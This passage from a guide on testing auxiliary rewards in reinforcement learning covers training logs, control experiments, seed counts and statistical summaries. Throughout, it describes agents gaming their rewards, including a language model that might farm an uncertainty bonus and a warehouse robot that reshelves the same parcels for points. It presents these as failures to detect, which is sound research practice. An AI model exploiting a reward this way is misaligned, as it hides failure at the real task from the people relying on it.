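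Judged by task return alone, any of these failures could look like the effect of a bonus that changes the optimal policy. Even the ideal potential, the task's optimal value function, can appear to fail. With that potential on a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko's agents learned the route quickly if their Q-values started at 0, but had not learned it after 100,000 steps if they started at 1 or -1. One would expect this from Wiewiora's equivalence between potentials and starting values. A designer should therefore try adding a few different constants to the potential before blaming the shaping reward.

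### During training

The basic safeguard is to log the task return separately from the auxiliary return. The invented figures in this table illustrate why. The reference is a policy trained on the task reward alone.

| Steps (millions) | Mixed return | Weighted auxiliary return | Task return | Reference policy's task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
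| 3 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The task return peaks at three million steps and then falls by more than half, while the mixed return rises throughout. A designer who plots only the mixed return would see steady progress. A fall like this could also come from an unstable update or a harder set of starting positions. To check, the designer can score the saved policies from three and five million steps on the same starting positions, with the same frozen bonus.

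If the method uses a Lagrange multiplier, the multiplier should fall for the first three million steps, while the agent is ahead of the reference, and then rise. A multiplier that keeps rising while the task return doesn't recover suggests that the bonus still outweighs the task reward, although the multiplier's steps may just be too small. A flat or falling multiplier is reassuring only if the reference policy has found some task reward.

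The estimate behind the multiplier, such as the one Chen and colleagues use in EIPO, can also be wrong, especially early in training. The simplest check is to run both policies for some episodes without training and compare their task returns. The same episodes show how far each critic's prediction at the start of an episode is from the return the policy earns.

HEPO allows a further check because Lee and colleagues estimate the gap in two ways and average the results. The first estimate uses the reference policy's critic on the agent's data, and the second uses the agent's critic on the reference policy's data. With exact critics and enough data, the two are equal. Suppose the agent takes path A half the time and the reference policy always enters room B, so the true gap in task return is 0.45. If the agent's critic values the start at 0.2 instead of 0.45, the first estimate is still 0.45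 but the second is 0.2. A persistent difference like this suggests critic error, but it can't be seen from the average alone.

A designer who can predict how an agent might exploit an auxiliary reward can also log that behaviour. In *ERR+*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model extra reward when its uncertainty about the next token dropped during a correct answer. The model could exploit this by repeatedly making itself uncertain and then certain again. They therefore tracked the ratio of rises in uncertainty to rewarded drops, and the number of switches between rising and falling uncertainty per answer. The ratio stayed near 1 and the number of switches fell from 1,013 to 610, so they concluded that the model wasn't exploiting the reward.

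These measurements don't establish that. Total rises minus total drops must equal the difference between the final and initial uncertainty, so over a long answer the ratio of the two stays near 1 however much the model farms the bonus. The number of switches fell mostly because the answers got shorter, from 2,281 tokens to 1,324. The rate per token was 0.44 before and 0.46 after. Accuracy on the same problems rose from 86.6% to 88.6%, which is better evidence that the bonus did no harm. Unexplained changes in answer length, like those under the confidence rewards, are also worth logging.

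### After training

Control experiments can show what the bonus contributed, but each result has more than one possible explanation.

| Check | Result that suggests divergence | What else could cause it | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the task reward alone | This agent earns more task return than the mixed agent | The mixed agent was tuned less or learned more slowly | Score both agents on the mixed reward |
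| Train on the auxiliary reward alone | High auxiliary return with little task return | The task reward is hard to reach by any route | See whether another agent reaches it |
| Remove the bonus and keep training | Task return rises | The agent was still improving anyway | Continue a copy with the bonus |
| Plant a distraction | The agent abandons the task for it | The agent never learned the task | Start with an agent that already does the task |

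A fall in task return after the bonus is removed doesn't show that the bonus was safe. The agent may have relied on it to explore, as the PIES agents did in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The critic's value estimates may also still include the old bonus and need time to adjust. The designer should therefore retrain the critic or wait for the task return to settle before comparing it with the copy's.

A planted distraction, such as EIPO's corridor of moving dots, is the most direct test because the designer knows how much it is worth. In a copy of the A-or-B choice, the designer could start with an agent that already takes path A and raise the bonus in room B in small steps. A perfectly trained agent with a plain bonus should switch near $c = 0.09$. If the agent switches well below that, something is wrong with the training or the code. If it never switches, it may have stopped trying room B, so the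 designer should make it enter occasionally. A method described as policy-invariant should bring the agent back to path A at any value of $c$.

Bahrpeyma recommends testing any claim of robustness with a deliberately misleading signal. For an auxiliary reward that changes during training, he also recommends a control with the changes switched off. Without this control, researchers can't tell whether a good result comes from the reward's content or its ability to adapt.

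### Comparing methods fairly

Two training runs with the same settings can end with very different scores, because the random starting weights and the agent's random choices differ. Researchers therefore repeat each experiment with several random seeds. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the improvement to be detected, the standard calculation gives the number of runs per method as

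$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, the squared bracket is about 7.85. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes about 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points takes about 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs.

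With very few seeds, even the estimate of the spread across runs is unreliable. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, three runs on each of two tasks happened to agree closely, and the next 17 contradicted them. Fixing the seeds in advance doesn't help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) points out that this doesn't show how the method would do with other seeds, and that the chosen seeds may favour one method.

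Agarwal and colleagues recommend two summaries for tests with many tasks. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the normalised scores, pooled from every run on every task. The probability of improvement, which the EIPO and HEPO tests also used, is the chance that a run of one method beats a run of the other on the same task, averaged across tasks.

To get an interval for either summary, they resample the runs within each task with replacement, recompute the summary, and repeat this many times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. In their tests, this worked well with ten runs per task, but the intervals were too narrow with three.

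The interquartile mean and the probability of improvement can both hide cases where the agent pursues a bonus instead of its task. In an invented example, an agent with no bonus scores 1 on each of 20 tasks. Adding a bonus raises the score to 1.01 on 16 of them, but on the other four the agent pursues only the bonus and scores 0. The interquartile mean rises to 1.01 because it discards the lowest quarter of scores, which includes all four failures, and the probability of improvement is 80%. The ordinary mean falls to 0.81. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs above each score, which would show the four failures.

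Reporting only the best score from each run can hide a collapse in task return. In the invented training log above, the best task return is 0.80, but the final one is 0.30. Agarwal and colleagues found that the choice between best and final scores could change results by more than the real difference between algorithms.

Choosing the best seeds causes a similar distortion. In their main results, Jiang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 68.4%, which they describe as the best of four seeds. In an appendix, they report a four-run mean of 66.1% with a standard deviation of 0.61. With that mean and standard deviation, none of the four runs could score above about 67.2%, so the 68.4% must come from other runs or from choosing the best seed separately for each test.

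Every method also needs the same tuning effort, including the one with no bonus. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) warn that popular algorithms are sensitive to their settings, so a fair comparison has to account for how researchers choose those settings. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), the ranking of algorithms on continuous-control tasks still depended on the tuning budget after scores had begun to level off. Extra seeds can't correct for this, because they only measure how much results vary under the same settings. A reasonable procedure is to give each method the same number of tuning trials, choose settings by task return and then run them on new seeds.

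### Evaluating the real goal

An agent can pass all these checks while exploiting a mistake in the task reward. If the warehouse robot earns 400 points in a shift by reshelving the same few parcels, only counting the parcels at the end will show that just 60 are in place.

Bahrpeyma recommends comparing a learned or replacement reward with a separate measure throughout training, such as human judgements that the training process never uses. The same comparison is useful for a hand-written task reward. If the points keep rising while the number of shelved parcels stays the same, the designer needs to fix the task reward, and adjusting the bonus won't help.

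The size of the sample limits what such an evaluation can rule out. If people review 300 randomly chosen episodes and find no cheating, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1% of episodes, provided they would recognise it. They should also review the episodes with the highest rewards, where an exploit is most likely to appear. If the designer uses the reviewers' verdicts to decide which agent to keep, the final agent needs a new evaluation, because the selection may have favoured agents that only look good to them.
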